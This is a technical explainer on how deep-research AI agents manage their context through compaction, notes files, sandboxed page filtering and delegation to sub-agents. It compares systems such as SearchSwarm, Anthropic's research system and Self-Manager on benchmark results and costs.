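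Every method improved both models, by between 8 and 19 points. Differences of two or three points between methods are within run-to-run variation. Folding was clearly the best for Qwen3.5 but not for GLM-4.7, and Xia and colleagues suggest that folding suits models that are already strong agents. It also did best with GLM-5.0, which scored 60.0% with folding and 44.6% without.

The agents gave up less often, but many then reached the 100-turn limit without an answer. They also made roughly twice as many tool calls or more, so some of the improvement comes from extra searching. Lowering the compaction threshold from 64,000 to 32,000 tokens also increased the number of calls, from 41.7 to 57.7, but raised accuracy by only 1.6 points.

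The improvement is smaller on harder questions. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the discard-all rule and a check that the answer meets every condition. Together, these added 14.0 points on BrowseComp but 6.8 on the paper's new benchmark, where the model still answered only 16.8% of questions correctly.

### Filtering pages in a sandbox

All of these methods shorten text that has already entered the context. A developer can also keep most text out of the context. *Reproduce Claude's agentic search benchmark scores in the Messages API* (Li, 2026) publishes the harness Anthropic uses to do this. The model can directly call only one tool, which runs Python in a sandbox, a closed environment. That code can search the web and fetch pages. The pages stay in the sandbox, and the model sees only what the code prints.

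A single question can take more than 50 page fetches. At 8,000 tokens a page, 50 fetches would put 400,000 tokens into the context window of a plain loop. For the broad question, the code could fetch every company's board page and print only the lines that contain "director".

The model writes the filter before it has read the page, so the filter may drop text the agent needs. On the chained question, a program that printed only sentences containing "mother" would miss "Alexander, son of Margaret Montgomerie". If the code has saved the page, the agent can run a different filter without fetching the page again.

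Long searches still need compaction. Li's settings for BrowseComp give the model a total budget of 3 million tokens and trigger compaction at 200,000. The harness shows the model its budget so that it can pace its search and not stop too early. On DeepSearchQA, a set of 900 questions that often require a list of answers, most searches use less than a million tokens and so fit in the latest model's context window.

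Li also found that the wording of the compaction instructions matters. Anthropic's default instructions don't tell the model to preserve the question. After compaction, the agent still had its findings but no longer had the question, so it often asked the user to repeat it, which scored zero. Li's version requires the summary to begin with the original question, word for word, then list the sources, the data, any partial answers and the remaining work, and repeat the required answer format.

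Models also differ in how much they benefit from a higher token limit. Anthropic's earlier tests triggered compaction at 50,000 tokens and allowed up to 10 million in total. Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate as the total limit rose from 1 million to 10 million, but the older Sonnet 4.5 did not benefit.

### A lost detail, and a file that saves it

Even careful instructions can't specify which small facts will matter later. Suppose an agent working on the broad question reads in a press release, at step 30, that Maria Lopez left the board of Northgate, an invented software company, on 3 March. It leaves her off the list. At step 32, the context reaches its threshold, and the summary keeps only "Northgate: nine directors found, complete".

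In step 50, the agent checks its list against an outdated business directory that shows Lopez as a tenth director. Nothing in the context explains the difference, so the agent assumes it missed her and adds her to the answer.

An agent with a notes file would have saved one line in step 30:

```
Northgate | Maria Lopez | left 3 March | address of the press release
```

At step 50, it searches the file for "Northgate", finds the line and leaves her out. This takes two short tool calls, and the file can grow to hundreds of lines without taking up space in the context.

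The file helps only if it survives compaction and the agent can find it afterward. It would survive in Li's harness, which reuses the same sandbox from turn to turn. To help the agent find it, the compaction instructions should require the summary to include the file's name. The agent might still fail to note something that later matters, so a harness can also save every page automatically. The agent can then search the press release itself for "Lopez".

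### Delegation as context management

Starting a sub-agent has much the same effect on the manager's context as folding a branch. *SearchSwarm* therefore argues that its design is a form of context management in which one model, acting as both manager and sub-agent, writes the brief and the findings instead of following a fixed rule. Xia and colleagues also classify sub-agent calls as one of three kinds of context management.

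A manager should therefore be compared with a single agent that also manages its context. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) lists BrowseComp scores with and without context management for eight models, and the gains range from 12.9 to 21.4 points. A manager that beat a plain loop by 15 points might have no advantage over a loop with a simple discard rule. SearchSwarm's model scored 68.1%, 24.7 points more than the Tongyi model it started from. But the Tongyi score came from a run without context management, and SearchSwarm's model had further training, so the difference doesn't measure the value of delegation.

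The comparison should also account for the number of searches each method uses. Xia and colleagues ran the plain loop eight times per question, removed the runs in which the agent gave up or was unsure, and took a majority vote among the rest. With this procedure, Qwen3.5 scored 62.3% on BrowseComp, more than any method achieved in one run. When the number of tool calls was equal, the best context management still scored higher on BrowseComp, but repeated plain runs did as well or better on xbench-DeepSearch, where agents gave up less often.

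A manager with search sub-agents can score only slightly higher than a strong single agent. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with compaction for both the single agent and the manager. The manager and its sub-agents scored 86.8%, 2.8 points more than the best single agent, but the two setups had different token limits.

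## Handing a search to a sub-agent

A manager starts a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call. It names the delegation tool and writes a brief, much as it would name the search tool and write a query. The harness opens an empty context, puts the brief in it and runs a second search loop. When that loop ends, the manager receives the findings as the result of its call. In outline, the delegation tool is a short function:

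```
function call_sub_agent(brief):
    context = sub_agent_instructions + tool_descriptions + brief
    findings = run_search_loop(context)
    return findings
```

The search loop can be the one a single agent already uses, so a developer with a working single agent only has to add this function, a description of the new tool and instructions for each role.

*SearchSwarm* expresses the same process in a short notation. The record of a whole run is:

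*H* = (*q*, (*τ*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀), (*τ*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁), …, *y*)

It starts with the user's question *q* and ends with the answer *y*. Each step in between has a thought *τ*, an action *a* and an observation *o*. If the action at step *t* is to call a sub-agent with a brief *b*, the harness starts a second record:

*H*ˢᵘᵇ = (*b*, (*τ*₀ˢ, *a*₀ˢ, *o*₀ˢ), (*τ*₁ˢ, *a*₁ˢ, *o*₁ˢ), …, *r*)

This record has the same form, but it starts with the brief and ends with the findings *r*. The manager then sees only one thing from it:

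*o*ₜ = *r*

The manager and the sub-agent exchange only a brief and the findings, so information can get lost when the manager writes the brief and again when the sub-agent writes the findings.

Handing searches to sub-agents keeps the manager's context small. SearchSwarm gives the manager a context of 128,000 tokens and each sub-agent 64,000. Five sub-agents could use 320,000 tokens in total, but if each returned 1,000 tokens of findings, the manager's context would grow by only 5,000 tokens plus the briefs.

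Follow-up questions can take extra work because every call in SearchSwarm starts a fresh context. If the manager needs one more detail from a page, it has to open the page itself or brief a new sub-agent. SearchSwarm's sub-agents also have no delegation tool, which keeps the hierarchy at two levels.

### Open Deep Research, an early example

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, published an open copy of OpenAI's Deep Research two days after the original came out. It built the first version in about 24 hours, according to *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025). The code for *Open Deep Research* sets up a manager and one search agent. Both use the same model, which is OpenAI's o1 by default.

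| | Manager | Search agent |
|---|---|---|
| How it acts | Writes Python code | Writes structured tool calls |
| Tools | Image viewer, file reader, search agent | Web search, page visits, scrolling, finding words on a page, archived pages, file reader |
| Step limit | 12 | 20 |
| Updates its plan | Every 4 steps | Every 4 steps |

The manager's code calls the search agent like any other Python function, with one text argument called "task", and can store the findings in a variable for later steps. The manager has no web tools of its own, so even a simple lookup goes through the search agent. If the manager delegates once per step, the limits allow up to 240 browsing steps.

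The prompts come from smolagents, Hugging Face's library for building agents. Before the first step, the model lists the facts it has, those it needs to look up and those it needs to work out, and then writes a plan. At each update, it receives the history so far and the number of steps remaining, and revises the list and the plan. The prompt lets a stalled agent start over with a new plan.

Much of the prompt text is meant to make the manager write longer briefs. It falsely describes the search agent as "a real human" who therefore needs a very verbose task description. The search agent's description calls for full sentences instead of keywords, with as much context as possible, especially about the relevant time period. If the brief is still unclear after some searching, the search agent can return a request for clarification instead of an answer.

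In *My Notes on Open Deep Researcher*, Gulati ran the system with the smaller o3-mini model on a GAIA question, which asks for the zip codes of the places where the fish species from *Finding Nemo* had been found as a non-native before 2020. The manager planned to identify the species, have the search agent find the official records, extract the locations and match them to zip codes. The system found the right answer, 34689, in 2 minutes and 24 seconds. The run used 45,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens and cost about 6 cents.

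Hugging Face took its text browser and file reader from *Magentic-One*, an older Microsoft system. Its manager, called the Orchestrator, directs four specialists, which browse the web, read files, write code and run code. The Orchestrator keeps two written records. According to Microsoft, the task ledger holds facts, guesses and the plan, while the progress ledger tracks what the agents have done and which one has the next sub-task. If the work stalls, the Orchestrator revises the task ledger. Hugging Face replaced the ledgers with updates at fixed intervals and used only one sub-agent.

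Open Deep Research scored 55.15% on GAIA's validation questions, compared with about 46% for Magentic-One and 67.36% for OpenAI's Deep Research. It is hard to tell from these scores how much delegation helped, because Hugging Face didn't report a run without the search agent. The same setup scored only 33% when the agents wrote their actions as structured data instead of code. The team also prepared some test files by hand, adding a screenshot of each single-page PDF and spreadsheet.

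GAIA scores have risen a lot since then. *SearchSwarm*, published in June 2026, lists 76.4% for GPT-5, 82.5% for its own model and 84.5% for Step-3.5-Flash. These scores may not be on the same questions as Hugging Face's 55.15%, which is 91 correct out of 165. Many search papers use a text-only subset of 103 validation questions, and 82.5% would match 85 correct out of 103.

Delegation didn't prevent Open Deep Research from running out of context. In comments on the Hugging Face post, users of the public demo reported errors from requests of 419,624 and 709,582 tokens, but the model's limit was 128,000. A sub-agent's context can still overflow, so it needs the same limits and page tools as any other search loop.

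### What to delegate

SearchSwarm's manager delegates searches that take many steps and does short ones itself. *SearchSwarm* argues that finding a single fact can use many tokens without requiring much thought, and that these tokens leave less room in the manager's context for planning and checking.

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives more specific criteria. A separate context is most useful when:

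- the sub-task produces more than about 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task;
- the sub-task is well defined, with clear criteria for what to extract;
- the work is a lookup or retrieval whose results need filtering before use.

Its example is a customer-support agent that needs the status of one order to diagnose a technical fault. The order history takes up more than 2,000 tokens, but a sub-agent can reduce it to the 50 to 100 that matter.

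Outside such cases, the overhead tends to outweigh the benefit. In Anthropic's tests, multi-agent systems typically used 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from repeating context for each agent, coordinating the agents and summarising results. Anthropic also describes teams that spent months building elaborate multi-agent systems and then found that better prompts for a single agent worked just as well.

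The chained question is too small to benefit from delegation. In the single loop, finding Hugh's father added 1,300 tokens to the context. Delegating that search would add only 250, with 150 for the brief and 100 for the findings. But the sub-agent would also have to process its own instructions and tool descriptions. If these took up 1,200 tokens, as they did for the single agent, the total over all model calls would rise from 13,000 tokens to 14,000.

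A longer search can reverse the result. Suppose a search takes 30 rounds at 3,000 tokens each, and the manager makes 20 more model calls afterwards. If all 90,000 tokens stay in the manager's context, those 20 calls reprocess them for a total of 1.8 million tokens. If a sub-agent does the search and returns only 1,000 tokens of findings, the total is 20,000. This is why *Build a deep research agent*, a course on smolagents, can present separate memories as a way to reduce cost. But a single agent with compaction would also avoid much of this repetition, and Anthropic notes that compaction has made context limits less of a reason to add agents.

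The developer also has to decide how to divide the work. Anthropic recommends dividing it by the context each part needs. For example, market trends in Asia and in Europe can go to different agents because neither agent needs the other's pages. Dividing by type of work is usually worse. In one Anthropic experiment, separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing software used more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

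A research system with separate agents for searching, reading and judging sources would probably have the same problem, since each agent would need the previous one's context. It makes more sense to give one sub-agent a whole sub-question. The two steps of the chained question are easy to separate because the second needs only a name and a title from the first. A search that has already ruled out 20 candidates is harder to hand over, as the brief would have to list them all.

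### Writing the brief

The sub-agent's work depends heavily on the brief. *SearchSwarm* reports that sub-agents given only a bare instruction tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts the manager had already confirmed. Its prompts tell the manager to write as if to a new collaborator. Besides stating the task, the brief should explain why it matters, what the manager has established, what remains uncertain, which leads it has tried or ruled out, and what result it needs back. The brief should also separate facts, hypotheses and gaps, or the sub-agent may mistake a guess for a fact.

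Take Northgate, the invented software company from the broad question. The manager has found nine directors on the company's website, but a business directory lists a tenth, Maria Lopez. A poor brief for the next step would be:

```
Find the directors of Northgate.
```

The sub-agent would probably find the company's website, list the same nine people and stop. It might also find the directory and return all ten. Either way, the manager would learn nothing new. A good brief would be:

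```
Task: Find out whether Maria Lopez is still a director of Northgate,
the software company. If she has left, find the date.

This search matters because the user wants the current directors of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. Northgate is one of them, and Lopez is the only director still in doubt.

Established: Northgate's own board page lists nine directors and
does not include Lopez. [address]

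I'm not sure whether she is a tenth director. A business directory lists her as one but gives no date. [address] The entry may be out of date, but that is a guess I have not checked.

Already done: I have read both pages. Do not look up the other nine
directors again.

Where to start: Company press releases and regulatory filings from
the past year.

Return: "Still a director", "left" or "not established", with the
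date, the sentence that supports it and the address of the page.
If sources disagree, report both.
```

The good brief is roughly 200 tokens long, much shorter than a page of search results. It also gives the sub-agent a clear stopping point. The list of work already done matters most when the manager sends out several sub-agents at once, because they can't see each other's searches. In deepset's *Deep research agent*, a guide for the company's Haystack framework, the manager splits an inquiry into a few focused sub-questions that don't overlap.

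A detailed brief can still be wrong. In Cai and colleagues' case study, the weak manager asked for the Earl's mother, and a sub-agent that had seen only this request could not have known that the user wanted his father's mother. Copying the user's question into every brief would give the sub-agent a chance to notice the mistake. But the sub-agent might then try to answer the whole question, so the brief should also state which part it has to answer.

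Even the sample brief in *SearchSwarm* doesn't fully follow the paper's own advice. The sub-agent's task is to check whether the construction company Fulton Hogan led two joint ventures, one building a motorway and one a railway. The brief includes five suggested search queries and some established facts, such as when work on the railway began, but it leaves out the user's question and why the leadership of the ventures matters. The sub-agent did well anyway, perhaps because the brief's questions were so precise.

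### What the findings need to contain

Without sources, the manager has no way to tell a well-supported finding from an invented one, because it never saw the pages. *SearchSwarm* therefore requires the sub-agent to cite a source for every important conclusion. The cited text has to state the claim or directly imply it, and a page on the same topic isn't enough. If the sub-agent saw only a search extract and never opened the page, it has to mark the citation accordingly. It also has to report disagreements between sources and name any gaps. For the question about Lopez, the findings might be:

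```
Maria Lopez is no longer a director of Northgate. A company press
release gives 3 March as the date she left the board. [1]

The business directory still lists her but gives no date. [2]

Not established: whether Northgate has appointed a replacement.

[1] Northgate press release, [address]
[2] Business directory, [address] (search extract only)
```

The manager can open the first address and check the date in one call. The last line of the text is also useful because a replacement could make the list of nine incomplete.

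Prompts differ somewhat on how long findings should be. The Hugging Face prompt rules out one-line answers, asks for as much information as possible, and warns that anything left out of the final answer will be lost. SearchSwarm's prompt also asks for complete findings, but tells the sub-agent to leave out any claim that might be wrong. Longer findings reduce the need for follow-up searches, but they also put some of the text that delegation was meant to keep out back into the manager's context.

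A sub-agent should report its findings even when its search fails. Hugging Face prompts its sub-agent to return as much context as it can even if it didn't solve the task. If the sub-agent lists the queries and pages it tried, the manager can put them in the next brief to avoid repeating the same search.

The harness can also keep a copy of the findings outside the manager's context. In deepset's system, the harness adds each sub-agent's summary to a shared list of notes, and a separate writer later turns the list into the report. The list serves the same purpose as a single agent's notes file.

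### Which judgements stay with the manager

The manager is the only agent that sees the findings from every sub-task. In *SearchSwarm*, it therefore decides which hypothesis to pursue, which of two conflicting findings to believe and when to stop. It also has to check any finding that would change the direction of the search before relying on it. The sub-agents gather evidence and test the leads they receive.

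The trained SearchSwarm model does seem to check its sub-agents' findings. On GAIA, 26.4% of the manager's tool calls opened a page and only 11.1% ran a search. The developers explain that the manager often follows the links in the findings. The sub-agents searched more often than they opened pages, with searches making up 46.5–76.6% of their calls, depending on the benchmark.

One of the paper's sample runs shows the value and limits of this checking. The question contains seven clues about an Australian motorway, including that the lead construction consortium had also built the first section of a national railway. The manager gave different clues to three sub-agents, and all three answered with the Coomera Connector in Queensland.

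The manager then compared this answer with each clue. One didn't quite fit, because the motorway and the railway had different consortia and Fulton Hogan was the only company in both. The manager sent out two more sub-agents, one to find out who led each consortium and one to check the state premier's role in the funding. The first found that Fulton Hogan had led both, which was close enough to the clue, and the manager correctly gave the Coomera Connector as its answer.

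The agreement between the first three sub-agents was weaker evidence than it might seem, because they were copies of one model using one search engine and could easily have found the same pages and made the same mistake. The final explanation does contain a mistake. It says the name "Coomera Connector" became public in August 2025, but it also quotes a parliamentary answer from 2021 that already uses the name. The manager had concentrated on the facts that could change its answer, and the date the name became public was not one of them.

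A separate sub-agent can do some of the checking. Anthropic reports that this works well in many fields because a verifier needs only the finished work and the criteria for judging it. For research, the manager could give the verifier each claim with its source and ask whether the source supports it. The main danger is that the verifier approves everything after checking one or two items. Anthropic advises telling the verifier explicitly to complete every check, and including some checks that should fail. It also notes that stronger managers can increasingly judge a sub-agent's work themselves.

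### How much the prompts and the training helped

The developers of *SearchSwarm* first tested their prompts on DeepSeek V3.2, without any extra training, using 200 BrowseComp questions.

| Setup | Correct |
|---|---|
| Tongyi's framework, without delegation | 47.7% |
| The same framework with a delegation tool | 50.0% |
| SearchSwarm's full prompts | 57.7% |

In the second setup, the model received only the tool's input format and no advice on how to use the tool. It delegated much more often with the full prompts.

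With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or 3.5 percentage points. If the scores were independent, the difference between two of them would have a standard error of about 5 points. The true figure is probably lower because all three setups answered the same questions. The 2.3-point gain from the tool alone could easily be chance. The 10-point gain from the full system is the least likely to be chance, followed by the 7.7-point gain from the second setup to the third.

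It's also unclear how much of the gain came from delegation. The full prompts contain other advice that could help a single agent, such as comparing candidates side by side, avoiding near-duplicate queries and not settling for a vague answer. The developers didn't test this advice without the delegation tool. Simply discarding the context gave the same model a larger gain, though in a different harness and on a different set of questions.

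Good prompts don't always get a model to delegate. When the developers gave the same prompts and tools to Tongyi's model, which had not been trained to delegate, it never called a sub-agent. Developers who add a delegation tool should check the logs to see whether the model uses it.

To teach Tongyi's model to delegate, the developers then trained it to imitate recorded runs. They took questions from two open datasets, had other models answer them using the SearchSwarm prompts, and recorded every step. In some runs, one model played both roles, and they kept the records of both. In others, a strong manager worked with a weaker sub-agent, and they kept only the manager's record. They reasoned that the weaker sub-agent's unreliable findings would force the manager to divide the work more carefully and check more of the results.

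The training data included only runs that ended in a correct answer, and excluded those with repeated identical calls, invented sources or misused tools. During training, the model learned to predict its own thoughts and tool calls but not the text returned by tools or sub-agents. The manager therefore learned to respond to findings but not to produce them, which was learned separately from the sub-agent records.

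The table shows the BrowseComp results. All the models in it have 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time.

| Model | Delegation | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi's model | Off | 200 | 43.5% |
| SearchSwarm | Off | 200 | 52.0% |
| Qwen3 with SearchSwarm's training data | On | 200 | 66.5% |
| SearchSwarm | On | 1,266 | 68.1% |

The Qwen3 result shows that the method doesn't depend on Tongyi's earlier training, since this version of Qwen3 had no special training for deep search. SearchSwarm also scored 73.3% on BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and 80.8% on xbench-DeepSearch.

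On BrowseComp, more than 70% of the trained manager's tool calls were to sub-agents. Correct runs usually involved three to five of these calls, while wrong runs often involved many more. Many sub-agents also reached their 50-turn limit. As with a single agent, a long run often means the search is going badly.

The training seems to have improved written reports too, although the training questions all had short answers. The average score across four long-answer benchmarks rose from 50.0 for Tongyi's model to 64.2, close to the 64.9 of OpenAI's Deep Research. The increase on DeepResearch Bench alone was smaller, from 40.6 to 44.4.

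Part of the improvement did not come from calling sub-agents. With delegation off, SearchSwarm still beat Tongyi's model by 8.5 points on the 200 questions and by 6.8 points on BrowseComp-ZH. The developers suggest that the model had learned to break down a problem and keep track of its progress, which also helps an agent working alone. It may also have learned better search habits from the models it imitated.

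Switching delegation on appears to add another 16 points, from 52.0% to 68.1%, but these scores come from different sets of questions. The run without delegation also had no context management, and adding context management alone has given other models gains of that size. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context by fixed rules, scored 67.9%, 0.2 points below SearchSwarm.

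## Running several sub-agents at once

A manager can start several sub-agents at once by writing several delegation calls in one turn. The harness runs them in parallel, each in its own context, and returns their findings to the manager. The manager then looks for gaps and either starts another round or writes the answer. Sub-agents can't use each other's findings from the same round, so their tasks have to be independent.

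The broad question is easy to divide. The AI Engineer's *How Anthropic Built Multi-Agent Deep Research* gives the number of companies as 65, so one search and one page visit per company makes 130 tool calls. The manager looks up the list of companies itself because it needs the list to divide the work. It then writes 13 briefs covering five companies each, which gives each sub-agent about ten calls. If it runs five sub-agents at a time, the work takes three rounds, and the user waits for about 30 calls in a row instead of 130.

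When the sub-agents have returned their findings, the manager checks them against its list of 65 companies. At 1,500 tokens each, the 13 sets of findings total less than 20,000 tokens, so the whole comparison fits easily in its context. Suppose 63 boards are complete, one company has changed its name, and Northgate has the unexplained tenth director. The manager starts a fourth round with two narrow briefs, one for each problem, and then answers.

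### Anthropic's Research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the best-known system of this kind. The manager plans its approach and saves the plan to a memory outside its context, because the harness truncates any context that exceeds 200,000 tokens, which could remove the plan. It then briefs the sub-agents, which search, judge each result and adjust their next query. The manager combines their findings and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Once it has enough information, a separate agent adds the citations.

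Anthropic's early agents searched one step at a time, which was very slow. The developers then had the manager start three to five sub-agents in parallel, and had each sub-agent use three or more tools at once. These two changes cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries. Under the prompt that Willison quotes, the manager must start sub-agents in parallel, typically three, unless the query is straightforward. The manager can do a quick initial investigation but should leave extensive tool use to the sub-agents.

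The early managers were also poor at judging how much work a question needed, and some started 50 sub-agents for a simple query. Anthropic therefore wrote rules for scaling effort into the prompt:

| Type of query | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3–10 |
| Direct comparison | 2–4 sub-agents | 10–15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents | No number given, but clearly divided responsibilities |

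A comparison can thus take up to 60 calls, versus 10 for a simple fact. The rules still depend on the manager classifying the question correctly. The manager might mistake the chained question for complex research because it involves an earl and a family tree, although it takes two searches.

Another problem was that short briefs led sub-agents to duplicate work. Anthropic at first let the manager write instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both looked into the supply chains of 2025. Anthropic later prompted the manager to give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Boundaries matter more when sub-agents run at the same time than when they run one after another, because the manager of parallel sub-agents can't read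 the first findings before it writes the second brief.

Human testers noticed something the automated tests had missed: the agents kept choosing content farms, sites written to rank highly in search engines, over lower-ranked academic PDFs and personal blogs. More sub-agents would not have corrected this, since they all had the same bias. Anthropic updated the prompts with advice on judging sources.

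Sub-agents can also save their output to files and send the manager only a reference. Anthropic recommends this for structured results, which can lose detail each time an agent copies or summarises them. For the broad question, each sub-agent could write its five boards to a table, and ordinary code could merge the tables so that the manager doesn't have to retype several hundred names.

A long run with many agents is expensive to repeat, so the system saves its progress regularly and resumes from where an error occurred. Anthropic also found that small changes to the manager could alter the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably. The developers started testing with about 20 realistic queries, enough to show the large effects of early prompt changes.

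### What the 90.2% gain measures

On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 manager with Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. This is a relative gain, so if the single agent had scored 40 out of 100, the manager and its sub-agents would have scored about 76.

The multi-agent system used more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many as a chat. These figures describe general use, not the test, but they suggest that the multi-agent system used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. The result therefore can't show how well a single agent would have done with the same number of tokens, for example by using compaction or by making several attempts and taking a vote. It also can't show how much running the sub-agents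 in parallel mattered, since they might have found the same answers more slowly by working one after another.

In Anthropic's analysis, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help spend enough tokens on the problem.

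That is a correlation across the runs Anthropic compared, and it doesn't mean that every extra token helps. Runs that end in a wrong answer are often the longest, as Liu and Zhu found for single agents and SearchSwarm's developers found for managers. The choice of model can also matter more than the token budget. Switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling Sonnet 3.7's budget.

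The manager's later 2.8-point lead with Claude Opus 4.6 was measured on a different benchmark and with a much stronger model, so it doesn't overturn the 90.2% result. But it gives a better idea of what delegation adds to a single agent that can already manage its context.

### Waiting for a round, or dispatching continuously

Anthropic's 2025 manager agent ran its sub-agents synchronously, waiting for all of them to finish before doing anything else. This design is simple to build, and the manager gets all the findings together. But the manager can't redirect a sub-agent that has gone wrong, and one slow search can block the whole system.

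With asynchronous dispatch, the manager keeps working while the sub-agents run. LangChain, which makes the LangGraph framework, recommends this approach in its documentation for long tasks and for cases where the manager may need to steer or cancel a running sub-agent.

A simpler improvement is to refill each free place immediately. In the forum thread *Parallel subagents*, a user of the code editor Cursor describes an agent that starts up to four sub-agents and waits for all of them before starting the next four. The user's remedy is a rolling window, which keeps a fixed number of sub-agents running. The two methods look like this for a limit of five:

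```
# Wait for each round
for round in groups_of_five(briefs):
    start every sub-agent in round
    wait until all of them have finished

# Rolling window
start sub-agents for the first five briefs
while any sub-agent is running:
    wait until one of them finishes
    save its findings
    start the next brief, if any are left
```

Suppose 12 of the 13 sub-agents on the broad question take 4 minutes each, and one in the first round takes 14. If the manager waits for each round to finish, the rounds take 14, 4 and 4 minutes, 22 in total. With a rolling window, the slow sub-agent occupies one place for 14 minutes while the other 12 sub-agents use the remaining four places and finish in 12 minutes, so the whole job takes 14 minutes. To go faster, the manager would have to stop the slow sub-agent or divide its brief.

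A rolling window can also handle some dependencies. In the Cursor user's version, a task can be set to start only after certain others finish. This would keep the chained question's tasks in the right order, but someone would still have to put the father's name into the second brief.

Fully asynchronous dispatch is harder to get right. Anthropic lists problems with coordinating results, keeping the agents' information consistent and handling errors that spread between sub-agents. Asynchronous dispatch can also use more compute, because a manager that reacts to 13 findings one at a time processes its context 13 times, while one that receives them in three rounds does so three times.

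### Self-Manager: sub-agents as threads

Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Manager*, built an asynchronous manager and measured what the asynchrony contributed. They borrow their terms from operating systems. The manager is the main thread, and each sub-agent is a subthread with its own context. For every subthread, the harness keeps a record called a thread control block. It contains:

- an identifier, the task and, once there is one, the result;
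- the tools the subthread may use and any context it received from the main thread;
- whether it is still running and for how long it has run.

After each of its actions, the main thread receives the current list of these records. It can then search the web itself, start more subthreads, stop one that is taking too long or delete a record it no longer needs. The harness keeps only the latest list in the context. In one sample run, the main thread decided that a subthread's task was no longer necessary and stopped it early, which a manager waiting for the whole round to finish couldn't have done.

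The table shows results with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model. FoldAgent is the context-folding agent of Sun and colleagues, and ReSum periodically summarises its history.

| Agent | DeepResearch Bench, overall | Citation accuracy | BrowseComp-Plus | Tool calls on BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 40.5 | 21.7% | 28.5% | 5.8 |
| ReSum | 42.8 | 32.7% | 31.2% | 6.3 |
| FoldAgent | 41.8 | 19.6% | 35.7% | 12.2 |
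| Self-Manager | 44.3 | 25.5% | 36.2% | 18.5 |

Self-Manager wrote the best reports of the four, though OpenAI's Deep Research scored 47.2. ReSum's citations were more accurate, so the abstract's claim that Self-Manager wins on all metrics is too strong. On BrowseComp-Plus, Self-Manager beat FoldAgent by half a point, which could easily be due to chance even with all 830 questions, and it made about 50% more tool calls.

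The comparison of running times is more useful to developers. Xu and colleagues estimated times and costs from token and tool-call counts, which removes the effect of network delays.

| Version | Estimated time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| FoldAgent | 117 seconds | $0.05 |
| Self-Manager | 130 seconds | $0.09 |
| Self-Manager, main thread waits for subthreads | 193 seconds | $0.07 |
| Self-Manager, one subthread at a time | 145 seconds | $0.07 |

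Letting the main thread continue while its subthreads ran cut the time by a third but raised the cost by about 29%. The version that ran several subthreads at once but waited for all of them to finish was slower than the one that ran them one at a time, so starting more searches at once doesn't guarantee a faster answer. FoldAgent ran everything in sequence and still finished first, partly because it made fewer tool calls.

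### SwarmBench: how much time parallel work saves

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models as managers. The benchmark has 400 examples from eight kinds of task, including 50 from WideSearch. The manager gets no tools and sees only part of the task material, so it has to delegate. Every manager chooses each sub-agent's model from the same fixed pool.

Two measures describe the parallel work. The parallelism rate is the average number of sub-agents running at the same time. The parallelism gain compares how long the work would take in sequence with how long it actually took:

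gain = *T*ₛₑᵣᵢₐₗ / *T*ₐcₜᵤₐₗ

In the example with 13 sub-agents, the searches would take 62 minutes if run one after another. Leaving aside the manager's own time, waiting for each round to finish before starting the next takes 22 minutes, which is 2.8 times as fast. A rolling window takes 14 minutes, which is 4.4 times as fast.

A high rate did not reliably produce a high gain. Kimi K2.5 can direct up to 100 sub-agents, according to the launch notice Willison quotes. It had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate. Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the manager organises the work, since sub-agents that wait for each other or repeat a search keep the rate high without saving time.

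A high rate didn't produce good answers either. On the WideSearch tasks, Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1 and GPT-5.4, the best manager, scored 38.7. Single agents scored between 5.1 and 8.1, but these were the smaller models from the sub-agent pool, so the benchmark doesn't compare GPT-5.4 as a manager with GPT-5.4 working alone.

The paper compares its parallel system with AOrchestra, a framework that also creates sub-agents as needed but runs them one at a time. With GPT-5.4 as manager in both, AOrchestra scored 38.6 on WideSearch, almost the same as the parallel system. Running sub-agents in parallel seems to have saved time on these table-filling tasks without improving the answers. On questions about large collections of documents, the parallel system scored 48.8 and AOrchestra 36.0, but the frameworks differ in other ways, so parallelism may not explain this gap.

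A language model graded the managers on how well they divided the task, delegated it and combined the results. They scored lowest on combining results, especially on WideSearch and on writing long texts. Giving GPT-5.4 notes drawn from earlier runs raised its WideSearch score to 41.6. In tests on four kinds of task, the most useful notes described what each sub-agent model was good at.

### When sub-agents make conflicting decisions

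Walden Yan of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, made the strongest objection to parallel sub-agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay published in June 2025, within days of Anthropic's post. Yan argues that every action contains decisions that nobody writes down, and that agents working from partial context will make decisions that conflict.

Yan's example is a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One sub-agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario, and another builds a bird that doesn't match it. Giving both sub-agents the original request helps only a little, because neither can see the other's choices. He recommends a single agent that keeps the full history, with a model to compress that history when it gets too long.

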